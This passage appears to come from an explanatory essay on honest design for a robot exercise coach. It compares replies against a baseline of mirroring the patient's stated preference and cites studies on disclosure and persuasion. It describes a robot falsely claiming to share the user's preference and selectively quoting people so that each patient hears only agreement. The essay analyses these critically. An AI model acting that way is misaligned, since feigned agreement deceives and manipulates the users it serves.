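Suppose a patient tells a robot coach that she prefers to exercise outdoors. The table compares five replies, using mirroring as the baseline.

| Design | What the robot might say | Cost in persuasion | Gain in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the opinion | "You chose outdoors." | Untested | Large, because she knows it is true |
| Attribute it to a named person | "Your physiotherapist Maria prefers outdoors too." | Untested on behaviour; slightly less rapport with characters on a screen | Large, if Maria really said so |
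| Say it was programmed | "My designers programmed me to recommend outdoors." | Untested on behaviour; slightly lower ratings in the videos for a script that included this | Large, if it is true |
| Keep it the same for every user | "I prefer outdoors." | Untested in coaching; users who disagree may trust the robot less | Partial, because it still claims a preference |
| Mirror the user | "I also chose outdoors." | None, as the baseline; about ten more wrist turns than small talk, for unclear reasons | None |

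A robot that is open about its programming could be more appealing in some cases. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), about 360 people watched a robot that either stated its limitations or made control statements. They liked the robot more when it stated its limitations (3.77 against 3.24). A patient may appreciate a robot coach that says it cannot see whether her wrist is straight, and she would also have less reason to trust it too much.

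Disclosure can reduce persuasion when it gives people a reason to distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. Those who read a short warning that the model was biased against their party changed their minds less than those who read a neutral message. The chatbot was trying to correct a mistake, so the warning made people less receptive to good information. Telling people that physiotherapists programmed a robot coach would probably not raise the same suspicion, but telling them that a gym company did might, and justifiably.

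The wording also has to match how the robot works. If a language model produced the recommendation, nobody programmed a preference for the outdoors, and a robot that said it was programmed to prefer the outdoors would be replacing one false claim with another. It could instead say that it has no preference and that its software suggested the outdoors.

Attributing an opinion to other people may weaken some remarks more than others. Before asking people how they felt, the Stanford chatbot sometimes mentioned a mood, either its own or other people's. People gave longer answers when it attributed a negative mood to others or a positive mood to itself. A coach could therefore probably say that other patients find an exercise hard without being less effective, though longer answers don't necessarily mean more exercise.

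Attributing opinions to other people can also hide a new form of mirroring. If Maria likes exercising outdoors and her colleague Tom likes the gym, a robot could quote Maria to patients who prefer the outdoors and Tom to patients who prefer the gym. Everything it said would be true, but each patient would hear only agreement. The designer could prevent this by having the robot choose whom to quote before it asks what the patient prefers.
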